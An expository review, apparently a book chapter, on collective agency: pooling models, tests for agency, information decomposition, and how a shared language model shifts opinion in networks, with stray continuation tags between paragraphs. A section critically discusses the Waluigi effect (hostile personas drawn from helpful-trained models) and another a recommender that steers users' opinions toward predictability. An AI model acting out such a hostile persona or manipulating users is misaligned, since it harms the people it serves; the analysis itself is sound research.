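However, a group usually can't achieve unanimity by splitting a fixed distribution into near-copies. When the differences are very small, the weighted gains and losses cancel to first order, so if one near-copy gains, another loses. The proof has an exception, which the paper's summary omits, for cases where these first-order effects are all zero. For example, the near-copies (0.90, 0.051, 0.049) and (0.90, 0.049, 0.051) each gain about 0.00001 nats.

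### Benevolent and antagonistic personas

Lee and colleagues use the model to explain the Waluigi effect, named after the rival of the video-game character Luigi. Some users claim that training a language model to be helpful can make it easier to draw out a hostile character. In the paper, Luigi is a component of the language model's output distribution that favours benevolent text, and a Waluigi is a component with the opposite tendency.

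When the weights change slightly, each component shifts the log-probabilities of the outcomes in its own direction, and the total change is the sum of these shifts. Suppose training increases the weight of Luigi, a benevolent component, but a limit keeps the model's overall distribution close to where it started. Changes in other components' weights must then cancel most of Luigi's effect. If no other benevolent component loses weight, a Waluigi must gain some.

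This theorem depends heavily on its conditions. If the limit on changes in the model's behaviour is loose enough to allow Luigi's effect, no Waluigi has to grow. Training could also compensate for Luigi by weakening other benevolent components. People who train a model to be helpful want its behaviour to change, so the tight limit that the theorem needs may not hold in practice.

A further theorem supports the surprising recommendation to bring out the Waluigi deliberately and then suppress it. If training can move the output distribution only a fixed distance, the largest possible cut in the probability of harmful output depends on the directions in which training can move it. Bringing out a Waluigi allows a larger cut if it adds a new direction that correlates with harm. But the formula squares the correlation, so a new benevolent component with an equally strong negative correlation would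 help just as much. The comparison also leaves out what it takes to bring out the hostile component.

The paper contains no experiments, and its main text cites two forum pages and a newsletter as evidence for the effect. Lee and colleagues caution that their components need not match any persona or circuit that researchers could find in a trained model. Someone would have to identify such components, change their weights and measure the harmful output before the recommendation could guide training.

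### From subagents to people and organisations

Any list of positive probabilities that add up to 1 counts as an agent in this model, including the odds of a loaded die. A system that chooses actions for their expected effects has to adjust its choices when those effects change, and a fixed distribution does not describe that adjustment. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's distribution depends on the preceding text, but they analyse one moment at a time. To apply the model to the council, someone would have to add the actions each department can take and describe how the department's choices depend on the consequences of those actions.

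People and organisations also distinguish what they expect from what they want. The paper's most general definitions allow for this by giving each member a welfare function separate from its probabilities, and the impossibility result for two outcomes then no longer holds. Suppose the health department wants a clinic but expects a nursery with probability 0.9, while the education department wants a nursery but expects a clinic with probability 0.9. The equal-weight pool gives each outcome probability 0.5, so each department sees the probability of its preferred outcome rise from 0.1 to 0.5. If the pool is a decision to toss a coin, both departments have gained something, but if it is only a joint forecast, they have just become more optimistic. A language model's output distribution is both its forecast of the text and the source of the text it produces, so the distinction between forecast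 and decision matters less for language models.

The welfare gap also compares the pool with a member's own distribution, as if the member could achieve that distribution alone, but health can't convert the building without education's consent. For an organisation, the right comparison is with what would happen if the members failed to agree, which might be an empty building. The weights also need explaining, because the model takes them as given, while in a council they would come from law, budgets or bargaining power.

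The members also never behave strategically. Suppose health gives a clinic 0.6, a nursery 0.3 and flats 0.1, while education gives a clinic 0.3, a nursery 0.6 and flats 0.1. If health instead reports 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, it gains 0.18 nats compared with reporting honestly, and education loses 0.14. Education then has a reason to exaggerate too. Moen's objection to voting on premises also applies here, because the group's apparent goals may reflect what its members chose to report. A model for people would have to treat each report as a move in a game and look for rules under which members do best by reporting honestly.

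Ngo's essay *Coalitional agency* makes a broader proposal centred on bargaining. It treats an agent's goals as subagents that look after their own interests and understand their situation. The agent also has a higher-level goal of making its goals more systematic, which bargains with the others. Outside incentives affect the strength of each goal's bargaining position and how easily the goals can make binding agreements, but they don't dominate the agent's behaviour. A goal that secured influence early can keep it even after other goals become far more capable, much as an adult may still honour a childhood ambition. Ngo thinks companies and countries can work the same way. His example is the United States, which was formed as a coalition of states and has balanced their rights against central power ever since.

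Ngo calls the essay's ideas speculative and vague, and one reader objected that the essay doesn't explain what a goal is. The assumption that subagents understand their situation is plausible for states and departments, and perhaps for broad worldviews within a mind, but Ngo concedes that it becomes less plausible for smaller parts.

Another essay, *Hierarchical Agency*, sets out requirements for a formal theory of such systems. The objects at every level should be of the same type, so a theory in which agents vote and produce a contract would fail, because a contract is not an agent. The logarithmic pool meets this requirement, since a pool of distributions is itself a distribution that can join a larger pool. The theory should also be able to describe real situations and represent intentions. The pool does less well on these requirements, for the same reasons that it is hard to apply to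 the council.

Binding agreements are the part of Ngo's proposal that is hardest to formalise. An agent may face strong pressure to break commitments that it made by mistake when it was less capable. Ngo suggests that an agent that breaks its past commitments gives its future self a reason to do the same, so agents might converge on keeping them, but he presents this as a question for research. Organisations can rely on contracts and courts, which the subagents of a single mind lack. Ngo also warns that if every part of a coalition has a say in every decision, the boundaries between the parts can break down and the whole can become steadily less able to function. He suggests that giving each subagent a clearly defined remit or reorganising the subagents from time to time might help, though they may not trust a reorganisation imposed from above.

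## How to test whether a network acts as one agent

The pooling model counts even a loaded die as an agent, so it can't distinguish a council that pursues a goal from one that only has habits. To tell them apart, an investigator can change the consequences of a system's actions and see whether it adapts, look for a boundary between the system and its surroundings, or measure how well the members' behaviour jointly predicts what happens next. These methods sometimes give conflicting results for the same system.

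### Changing what actions lead to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases an experimental procedure on the idea that an agent would act differently if its actions had different effects. The system's policy, the rule that maps its observations to its actions, has to change. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

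In the main example in "Discovering Agents", a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time and choosing left 30%. If somebody changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and the mouse learns this, it starts choosing left. An ordinary causal graph does not show that the mouse's decision depends on where the cheese is likely to be, because its arrows run from the decision to whether the mouse gets the cheese.

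Kenton and colleagues represent the dependence by giving every variable in a structural causal model a mechanism variable, which determines how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism behind the mouse's choice is its policy, and the mechanism behind its position is the slipperiness of the ice. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed and records which policies respond. Two further checks identify goals and decisions:

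- Cut a variable off from everything it affects. If the policy still responds to changes in that variable's mechanism, the system may value the variable for its own sake.
- Cut the supposed decision off from everything it affects. If the policy still responds, the response had nothing to do with the decision's effects, so it is no evidence of agency.

The mouse values the cheese for its own sake. It does not value its position, because it stops responding to the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese.

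We can apply the procedure to the housing office's recommender, which predicts how long each case will take and puts the quickest first. Suppose an officer handles one simple and one complex case a day, one in the morning and the other in the afternoon. At first, complex cases take 60 minutes in the morning and 90 in the afternoon, while simple ones always take 20. Later, complex cases always take 60 minutes, while simple ones take 20 in the morning and 50 in the afternoon, so handling the simple case first becomes the faster order.

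| | Complex case first | Simple case first |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 80 minutes | 110 minutes |
| After the change | 110 minutes | 80 minutes |

The recommender puts the simple case first in both situations because that case is always quicker. It does respond to some other changes; for example, if a new form cut complex cases to ten minutes, the next monthly retraining would move them to the front. But retraining would also do this if the officers ignored the ranking and opened files at random, so the recommender fails the second check. It predicts closing times and does not rank cases in order to affect them.

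A recommender that learned by trial and error which order saves the most time would pass, because it would switch from putting complex cases first to putting simple ones first after the change. Even then, the agent would be the recommender together with its retraining, because the ranking rule is fixed between retrainings and Kenton and colleagues do not count a fixed policy as an agent. They treat thermostats the same way. A thermostat would not adapt if the heater started to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known.

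The procedure can also reveal a goal that does not appear in a simpler graph. Some researchers worry that a recommender rewarded for clicks will push users towards extreme views, because extreme users are easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. In the simpler graph, such a system appears to have no incentive to change anybody's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the user model comes from. If engineers train it on past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predicted clicks, which in turn changes the system's policy. The system then influences its users' opinions in a goal-directed way.

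### The recommender together with its users

The officers use the recommender, and the same procedure can treat them together as a single system. Suppose the council charges the office for every refusal that a court overturns, and the supplier trains the recommender to minimise the office's total costs. Officers start to flag drafts that look doubtful. The recommender learns to schedule flagged cases early in the day, when officers have time to open the file, and wrongful refusals fall.

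This is not enough, because an officer paired with a tool that cannot adapt would also pass if the officer adapted. An investigator could rerun the month with the recommender's policy held fixed, and again with the officers' policies held fixed. If refusals fall only when both can adapt, the adaptation belongs to the combination. If they fall just as far with the recommender's policy fixed, the officers' adaptation explains the drop.

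A recommender and its users can also have a large joint effect without being an agent with respect to that effect. Suppose a video feed learns to maximise viewing time, users pick what they enjoy, and their town becomes angrier every year. The anger is a by-product if the feed and the users would keep doing the same things even if the same viewing began to calm the town. The feed's performative power, which is how far it can change its users' behaviour, is a separate question.

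The number of agents depends on how much detail the model includes. Kenton and colleagues analyse software in which an "actor" chooses actions on the advice of a "critic", which predicts the reward for each one. When the model includes both programs' choices and goals, both are agents. The actor's goal is a high predicted reward, and the critic's is an accurate prediction. A coarser model of the same software has one agent, with a reason to influence the world and the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate. By the same reasoning, an office and its officers could all be agents.

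A coarse model can make separate agents look like one, because the procedure assigns two decisions to the same agent when both respond to the same valued variable. Suppose two strangers who live on the same river each keep it clean. They count as one agent if the model contains only the river's cleanliness, but as two if it also contains each stranger's enjoyment of the river. The same is true of three officers who all want correct decisions. Kenton and colleagues' proof that their procedure finds the right agents assumes that separate agents do not share a goal variable.

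*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes the related objection that the mouse counts as an agent only when the modeller draws the mechanism variables, although the causal model is essentially the same either way. It also objects to a yes-or-no answer and proposes a continuous measure based on how well a supposed goal predicts behaviour.

Institutions are harder to test in practice than software because their members need time to learn about each change. Strictly speaking, the experimenter would also have to observe infinitely many repetitions. The proof also assumes that agents always choose the best available policy. An office might want fewer wrongful refusals and still fail to adapt because it has no money or its staff never read the rulings.

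### Looking for a boundary

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside statistically. Once an observer knows the state of the blanket, the inside provides no further information about the outside:

I(inside; outside | blanket) = 0

The blanket consists of sensory states, which affect the inside but are not affected by it, and active states, which affect the outside but are not affected by it. For the housing office, incoming files could be the sensory states, outgoing letters the active states, and the officers' private opinions the inside. If Cole hears about an applicant from a neighbour, the blanket fails, because Cole's opinion contains information about the applicant that is missing from the file.

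In active inference, a system behind such a boundary uses a generative model to choose its actions. The model represents how hidden states of the world produce the system's observations, and it represents the system's preferences as probabilities of observations. The system chooses the actions it expects to give the best combination of new information and preferred observations. It scores how preferred an observation is by its log-probability, which was also the measure of welfare in the pooling model.

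Identifying a group's generative model is harder. Earlier work described in *Applying the Free Energy Principle to Complex Adaptive Systems* relates individuals' local interactions to the behaviour of the collective. *As One and Many* (Waade, Olesen and colleagues, 2025) goes further and estimates the group's model from its behaviour, as psychologists do with human subjects.

Waade and colleagues simulated groups that repeatedly chose among three slot machines, one of which gave the usually preferred result with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.2. One member passed each result to 4, 8, 16 or 100 internal members, who already knew the odds and voted on the next choice. Another member turned the votes into an action. The researchers then treated the record of results and actions as if a single player had produced it, and fitted it with the same type of generative model that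 the internal members used. They estimated one number, the action precision α. A player with a high α almost always takes the best action, while one with an α near zero chooses almost at random.

When all internal members had the same α and the group chose each machine with a probability equal to its share of the votes, the group's α matched theirs. When the members' values differed, the group's α rose with their average, but more slowly. The group's α rose much faster when the group always chose the machine with the most votes. For example, if 100 members each choose the best machine 60% of the time and split their other votes evenly, the group chooses it 60% of the time under the proportional rule and practically always under the most-votes rule. Conflicting preferences produced a low α because the members' votes counteracted one another.

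These results show that a group's parameters can differ from those of its members, but not that the group is an agent, because Waade and colleagues built the boundary by hand and chose the form of the model in advance. The fitting procedure will return some value of α for almost any record of choices. A low value could mean that every member is indecisive, or that decisive members want opposite things. Waade and colleagues acknowledge that several models can produce the same behaviour, and that a group may not have a suitable model of its environment. A stronger test would check whether the single-player model predicts new choices better than a model that treats the members separately.

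The philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argue that a statistical boundary does not show that there is a real one. Suppose it rains on half of all days, a gutter matches the weather (wet or dry) 90% of the time, and a bucket under the gutter matches the gutter 90% of the time. The weather and the bucket share 0.32 bits of information. Given the state of the gutter, they share none, so the gutter is a Markov blanket between them, but nobody would say that the bucket acts. Waade and colleagues themselves note that the separation is statistical and "not necessarily also causal".

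The boundary can also disappear while the organisation's members, rules and powers stay the same. Suppose the housing office and the local court use the same language model, and an update makes both misread payslips. The officers' opinions now help to predict the court's, even for an observer who knows every file and letter, so the supposed boundary no longer separates the office statistically from the court.

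An intervention can test whether a boundary is real. If an investigator keeps the files fixed, changes the facts outside and finds that the officers' opinions change, information is reaching them by some route other than the files. But even a perfect boundary, which a sealed jar also has, shows only that the system is separate from its surroundings.

### Information that only the members together carry

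Partial information decomposition divides the information that several sources carry about a target. Information is unique if one source alone carries it, redundant if each of several sources carries it, and synergistic if the sources carry it only jointly. Two fair coins give a pure example of each:

| How the target depends on the coins | First coin alone | Second coin alone | Both coins | Type |
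|---|---|---|---|---|
| It copies the first coin, and the second is independent | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | Unique |
| It copies both coins, which always match | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | Redundant |
| It is 1 if independent coins differ, otherwise 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | Synergistic |

The target in the last row is the exclusive or (XOR) of the coins. Seeing one coin leaves the target as uncertain as before, but seeing both reveals it.

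Most cases mix the types. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, give the equations for two sources:

- I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn
- I(X₁; Y) = Red + Un₁
- I(X₂; Y) = Red + Un₂

There are three equations and four unknowns, so one unknown needs a separate definition. A common choice is to define the redundancy as the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y).

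The choice of definition changes how much synergy we find in the housing law, which grants a home only to applicants who are both eligible and in urgent need. Suppose each condition holds for half of all applicants, independently of the other. Together the two conditions provide 0.811 bits of information about the decision, and each alone provides 0.311. The common definition gives 0.5 bits of synergy. A definition that allows no redundancy between independent sources gives 0.189. Riedl and Rosas apply a third definition to the same logical rule, based on what someone could disclose about the pair without revealing either source, and get 0.311. They note that some of the properties people want from a definition are incompatible, so no definition is best for every purpose.

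Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applies the decomposition to groups over time. Let Xᵢ(t) be what member i does in round t, and let V(t) be a summary of the whole group, such as its total error. He uses three measures:

- Emergence capacity is the Syn term in the decomposition of I(Xᵢ(t), Xⱼ(t); [Xᵢ(t+1), Xⱼ(t+1)]). It measures what two members' present behaviour reveals only jointly about their joint future. The group's score is the median over all pairs.
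- The practical criterion is S = I(V(t); V(t+1)) − Σₖ I(Xₖ(t); V(t+1)). A positive score means that the group summary predicts its own future better than the members' separate contributions add up to.
- The coalition test uses I₃ = I(Xᵢ(t), Xⱼ(t), Xₖ(t); V(t+1)), the information that three members carry about the group's next state. The gain G₃ = I₃ − max(I₂) subtracts the information carried by the best pair among them. The group's scores are medians over all triplets.

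A hypothetical machine with two coins shows how the measures behave. At each step, it randomly turns over both coins or neither. The coins start out matching in half of all runs. Whether they match never changes during a run, so it can be predicted perfectly from the current state of the two coins, but either coin alone gives no information about it. The machine scores 1 bit on both emergence capacity and the practical criterion.

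Redundancy can mask synergy in the practical criterion. If ten members all copy one unchanging bit, the formula subtracts that bit ten times, giving a score of 1 − 10 = −9. A negative score therefore does not rule out synergy elsewhere in the group.

### Groups of language models in a guessing game

Riedl tested the measures on a game that psychologists had used with people. Each member of a group picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. Members can't communicate and don't know the group's size. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

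Suppose ten members' guesses have to add up to 137, and every member uses binary search, guessing the middle of the range still possible. In successive rounds they all guess 25, 12, 18, 15, 13 and 14. The last two guesses give totals of 130 and 140, and the group then keeps alternating between too low and too high. It wins only if members behave differently from one another, for example if seven guess 14 and three guess 13.

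To find out what makes the game hard, Riedl first ran 7,150 games with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. He varied the group size from 3 to 15 and the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, from 0 to 1, with 50 games for each combination. Each extra member cut the odds of success by about 8%, so the odds for a group of 15 were about 63% lower than for a group of three. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds by about 50%, which makes sense because identical members get stuck in this game.

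The main experiment had 600 groups of ten, with 200 in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, members received only the rules and advice to use binary search. In the persona condition, each member also received a character, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. In the theory-of-mind condition, members had characters and an instruction to think about what others might guess and to complement them.

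A raw score would be misleading, because a group stuck between 130 and 140 is perfectly predictable but never wins. Riedl therefore compared each group with shuffled versions of its own data. Swapping guesses among members within a round destroys stable roles. Shuffling blocks of two rounds breaks up longer patterns of coordination but keeps the simple swing between high and low. He also compared the groups with simulated ones that follow binary search mechanically, which win only when the target divides evenly by the number of members or by a similar accident.

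On the practical criterion, only about 3.5% of groups had a significant score individually, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. Across the pooled groups, after correction for time trends and chance, the median score was 0.07 bits, and it was significantly above zero in the plain (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶), persona (p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷) and theory-of-mind (p = 0.02) conditions. This is some evidence of synergy across the whole set of groups, but the effect is small and we can infer little from it about any particular group.

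Emergence capacity gave stronger but less stable results. About 37% of plain groups, 44% of persona groups and 18% of theory-of-mind groups had significant scores. Riedl then sorted guesses into three levels instead of two. With a correction for time trends, the plain and persona groups passed and the theory-of-mind groups did not. Against the simulated binary searchers, only the theory-of-mind groups passed (p = 0.025). Riedl considers this second test stricter and attributes the theory-of-mind groups' failure on the first to sparse data. That may be right, but which groups appear to have synergy still depends on the choice of baseline.

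The coalition test separated the conditions most clearly. I₃ was indistinguishable from zero in the plain and persona groups and clearly positive in the theory-of-mind groups (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). But G₃ was close to zero in the theory-of-mind groups, so adding a third member to the best pair did not improve the prediction of the group's next error. Riedl concludes that these groups became stable because members aligned with the shared feedback. In a separate analysis, members differed from one another most consistently in the theory-of-mind groups.

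The instruction to think about others did not make GPT-4.1 groups significantly more successful. Riedl also tested whether synergy and redundancy predicted success, measuring both over only the first ten rounds because groups that fail play longer and have more time to develop patterns. Neither predicted success alone, but their combination did (interaction β = 0.24, p = 0.014), and each increased the benefit of the other by about 27%. This fits the idea that a group needs both a shared aim and different contributions. The evidence that the instruction improved performance by increasing synergy was borderline (p = 0.053).

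Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, all from 2024 or 2025. The table gives the share of groups that won.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Giving the agents characters helped more reliably than telling them to think about others. That instruction lowered the success rate for three of the four models. In the GPT-4.1 experiment, it made no detectable difference which characters a group received. Qwen3 sometimes reasoned in circles about what the others might be doing, until Riedl told it to repeat its last guess if it kept reconsidering. Qwen3 groups won more than half of their games even though their I₃ was not significant, so a group can do well at this task and still fail the coalition test.

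The measures also have technical limits. The number of terms in a full decomposition grows so quickly that Riedl and Rosas consider it intractable for six or more sources. Emergence capacity therefore covers only pairs and would miss synergy among three or more members. Short records also inflate the estimates. For example, two unrelated coins appear to share about 0.04 bits on average when the estimate uses twenty tosses. Riedl corrects for this with smoothing and shuffled data, which matters a great deal when the effect itself is 0.07 bits.

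### Teams of people and AI systems

Riedl and Rosas extend the argument to people who work with an AI assistant. They reinterpret a study by Riedl and Ben Weidmann that estimated how well people answer questions alone and with an assistant. These turned out to be distinct abilities. People also improved on questions that the assistant could not answer alone. They switched from a wrong answer to a right one on 17–19% of the easiest questions and 31–38% of the hardest.

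Riedl and Rosas argue that the improvement on questions neither party can answer alone must be synergy, because it can't come from the person's own information, the assistant's own information or information that both have. They add that the assistant gave no detectable benefit to people with the lowest estimated ability to reason about other minds, which suggests that the benefit depends on how people engage with the assistant.

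The elimination has a gap because an assistant that fails a question may still produce a correct intermediate step, and a person who copies that step is using information the assistant had. Riedl and Rosas also count as synergy knowledge that the person already had but produced only after the assistant's prompting. A good reminder note could have the same effect, and few people would call a person and a note a collective agent. Riedl and Rosas describe the teams as one-sided, because only the human adapts. They also report that the original study estimated the synergy term directly and found it positive, so their case does not rest on elimination alone.

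### Synergy without a goal

The machine with two coins has as much synergy as two coins can have. But it would turn them over in the same way whatever the consequences of their matching, so it is not an agent in the sense used here. Riedl similarly concedes that synergy does not imply sophisticated cognition and occurs in simple processes such as contagion.

Counting only synergy about an important outcome would not show that a group has a goal, because the outcome may be important only to someone outside the group. If two passers-by bet on whether the coins match, the outcome matters to them, but the coins still have no goal. Riedl and Rosas require information about "task-relevant outcomes", but the researcher chooses the task. In Riedl's game, the aim of reaching the target comes from the instructions, and the measures include the group's error because Riedl selected it.

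Agency doesn't require synergy. When all the members of a rowing crew pull in the same way, their movements are highly redundant, but the crew still changes course when the current changes. Synergy is more useful for the narrower question of whether an adaptive group depends on its members' different contributions or could be replaced by copies of one member.

Changing the target halfway through Riedl's game could separate the two properties. Suppose a group has reached 137 with seven guesses of 14 and three of 13, and the target then moves without notice. If it moves to 150, one member can make up the difference alone by raising their guess from 14 to 27, so success would not show that the group as a whole adapts. If it moves to 300, at least five members have to change their guesses, because no guess can exceed 50. A group that reaches 300 has adapted jointly, but not necessarily by dividing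 roles, since ten guesses of 30 are enough. If the target moves to 305, the members also have to make different guesses, for example five of 30 and five of 31. A group that stayed near 137 in all three cases would have a coordinated habit, even if its earlier guesses contained a lot of synergy.

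## How a widely used language model shifts influence in a network

A group can settle on one opinion simply because its members keep listening to one another. The statistician Morris DeGroot published the standard model of this process in 1974. Each member starts with an opinion, expressed as a number, and in each round replaces it with a weighted average of their own opinion and those they hear.

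### The DeGroot model

Suppose the three officers now meet once a week to discuss what share of the drafts for late cases is wrong. The true figure is 20%. Adler starts at 10%, Banerjee at 20% and Cole at 30%, and they trust one another as follows:

| | Weight on Adler | Weight on Banerjee | Weight on Cole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Banerjee | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Cole | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

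After one week Adler is at 16%, Banerjee at 18% and Cole at 20%. After two weeks they are at 17.2%, 17.6% and 18%, and they end up agreeing on 17.5%.

In matrix form, p(t+1) = T p(t), where p lists the opinions and T is the table. The long-run opinion is an average of the starting opinions, weighted by the officers' influence weights. Adler's influence weight is the sum of all three officers' influence weights, each multiplied by the trust that officer places in Adler, so v_A = 0.6v_A + 0.4v_B + 0.4v_C. Because the three weights add up to 1, this simplifies to v_A = 0.4 + 0.2v_A, which gives v_A = 0.5. Banerjee and Cole have 0.25 each.

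The plain average of the starting opinions was 20%, the correct value. The officers moved away from it by talking, because Adler's opinion counts twice as much as either colleague's.

Opinions always converge in this model, whether or not they are true, if a chain of trust leads from every member to every other and the members are not caught in a fixed cycle. Two people who each adopt the other's last opinion, for example, swap opinions forever.

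### One language model that everyone consults

Now suppose the officers also ask the language model every week, and its answer starts at 5%. Each officer gives this answer the weight w and reduces the weights in the table so that the total stays the same. Each week, the language model's new answer is a weighted average of its previous answer, with weight s, and the officers' current opinions, with total weight 1 − s.

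Let c be the language model's influence weight. The officers then have 1 − c between them. The model puts weight s on its own answer and each officer puts weight w on it, so the rule that gave Adler's influence now gives:

c = s × c + w × (1 − c)

Solving for c gives c = w / (w + 1 − s). With w = 0.2 and s = 0.9, c = 0.2 / 0.3, so the language model has two thirds of the long-run influence even though each officer gives 80% of the weight to human opinions every week. If the model draws on the three officers equally, the group converges on 9.4%, less than half the true figure.

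The formula compares how much people draw on the language model in each round with how much it draws on them. It doesn't depend on the number of people or on how much they trust one another. Even with a thousand officers, the model would have two-thirds of the influence, and the officers would share the remaining third.

| Share the model keeps (s) | Influence if w = 0.05 | Influence if w = 0.2 | Influence if w = 0.5 |
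|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 17% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 29% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 67% | 83% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 95% | 98% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

As s approaches 1, the language model's influence approaches 100% for any positive w. The weight w then affects only how quickly people's opinions move toward the model's answer. If that answer never changes and people give it a weight of 1%, the gap between their opinion and the answer halves about every 69 rounds.

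This conclusion depends on the strong assumptions that nobody gets new evidence after the start and that nobody discounts a source for repeating itself. An officer who checked a few files every week would not drift all the way to 5%. A real language model also has no single opinion, because its answer varies with the wording of the question.

### Retraining on what people write

A supplier who retrains the language model on the officers' text lowers s and gives the officers some influence over the model. But their text already reflects the model's earlier answers, so the model partly learns from its own output.

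Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, analyse this loop. Their "AI aggregator" follows the same updating rule, with one difference. It starts without an opinion of its own, and its first output is an average of people's starting opinions. The weights in that average, the training weights, represent how much each person's text counts in the training data. Their first theorem gives the resulting consensus for any network:

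p* = (α + zT) p(0) / (1 + Σz), with z = (1 − s) α (I − (I − W)T)⁻¹

Here α is the row of training weights, W is a diagonal matrix of how much each person relies on the aggregator, and I is the identity matrix. When everyone relies on the aggregator equally, α's share is w / (w + 1 − s). The influence the language model had in the earlier example now passes back to people in proportion to their training weights.

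This can help or harm the office. With w = 0.2, s = 0.9 and equal training weights, the officers converge on 19.2%, closer to the truth than the 17.5% they reached on their own. If the supplier trains only on Adler's notes, perhaps because Adler writes the most, they converge on 12.4%, and Adler's influence rises from 50% to 84%.

The second theorem concerns whether a designer could choose good training weights without knowing the network in detail. Acemoglu and colleagues divide the population into a majority and a minority whose members are more likely to have links within their own group. If the majority is twice as large as the minority and the groups mix freely, it has two thirds of the influence, which matches its share of the population. As the groups separate, this rises towards four fifths, because majority opinions circulate among the majority before they reach the minority. The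 aggregator improves learning if it brings the consensus closer to the plain average of all starting opinions.

In the theorem, training weights pass if they produce an improvement at every level of segregation within a given range and for every pattern of reliance on the aggregator. When s is below a threshold, the weights that pass have measure zero, so a designer who picked weights at random would practically never find them. Above the threshold, a range of weights passes. The proof assumes severe segregation. If the majority is twice as large as the minority, the range of segregation levels must start above 4 and extend beyond 40, where 40 means that links within a group are 40 times as likely as links across groups. Acemoglu and colleagues note that these bounds are sufficient, not necessary.

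This is consistent with the earlier table, in which slow updating gave the language model nearly all the influence, because the effect of slow updating depends on the starting point. An aggregator that begins with a fair sample of people's independent opinions and changes slowly preserves that sample while the network distorts everyone else's views. If it begins with a mistaken 5%, slow updating preserves the mistake. The theorem therefore supports slow retraining only when the initial training data are good.

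When the majority is twice the size of the minority, training the aggregator with more than four fifths of the weight on the majority's text always makes learning worse, and more so as segregation increases. Putting more than half the weight on the minority's text improves learning only at intermediate levels of segregation, at least when people rely on the aggregator equally and not too much. It overcorrects when segregation is low, and when segregation is high, the minority's opinions dominate the aggregator's output.

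Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global aggregator with several local ones, each trained on people who know a particular topic. Local aggregators improve learning on every topic compared with having none, and replacing them with a global one worsens learning on at least one topic. This result partly follows from the model's assumption that people who know nothing about a topic start with the opinion zero and pass it on as if it were evidence, while local aggregators train only on informed people. The paper contains proofs but no data, and it proposes experiments on training weights as future work.

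### Conventions from pairwise play

Most experiments so far use populations made up entirely of language models. They show how these models respond to one another, but do not test how much a shared model influences people.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 agents play a naming game. In each step, two randomly selected agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw its last five games but was not told about a wider population. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each with 70 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

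Each of the four populations settled on one letter, and all except Llama 2's did so by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 and groups choosing from all 26 letters also reached consensus. Some letters won far more often than others, partly because of agents' individual preferences. With the full alphabet, agents strongly favour "A" from the start, and the group adopts it.

A group can also develop a preference that its members lack at the start. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents without memory chose M 50.8% of the time in 10,000 trials, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance. By their third game they chose it 56.3% of the time. Agents almost always repeated a letter that had matched and switched after a mismatch, but they responded unevenly to two mismatches in a row. After failing with M and then Q, they returned to M 85% of the time, but after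 failing with Q and then M, they returned to Q only 45% of the time. This asymmetry led to more matches on M, which made M more popular.

This bias has a source in individual behaviour, since it would show up in tests of a single agent given different game histories, though not in tests of isolated agents with empty memories.

The researchers then added agents that always played the other letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% (about one of the 48 agents in that test) to 67%, depending on the language model and the letter. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents.

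### Group size and the pull of the majority

Agents in the naming game meet one partner at a time. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, instead showed each agent the current opinions of all the others and asked which of two meaningless labels it supported. The agents had no memory and no reward for agreeing. Let m be the majority's margin, from −1 to 1. For nine of ten language models, the probability of choosing the first label was close to:

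P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

The same formula describes tiny magnets that tend to line up with one another. β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If 30 of 50 agents support the first label, m is 0.2, and an agent chooses that label with probability 0.60 when β is 1, 0.69 when β is 2 and 0.80 when β is 3.5. When β is below 1, the group stays near an even split. Above 1, a majority forms, but full agreement also requires β to exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size N. Even when everyone agrees, each agent switches labels with probability about e^(−2β), so at this threshold the expected number of dissenters is about one.

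In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, and Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo in none. For most of the language models β fell as groups grew, which gives each one a maximum group size:

| Language model | Largest group likely to agree fully |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | more than 1,000 |

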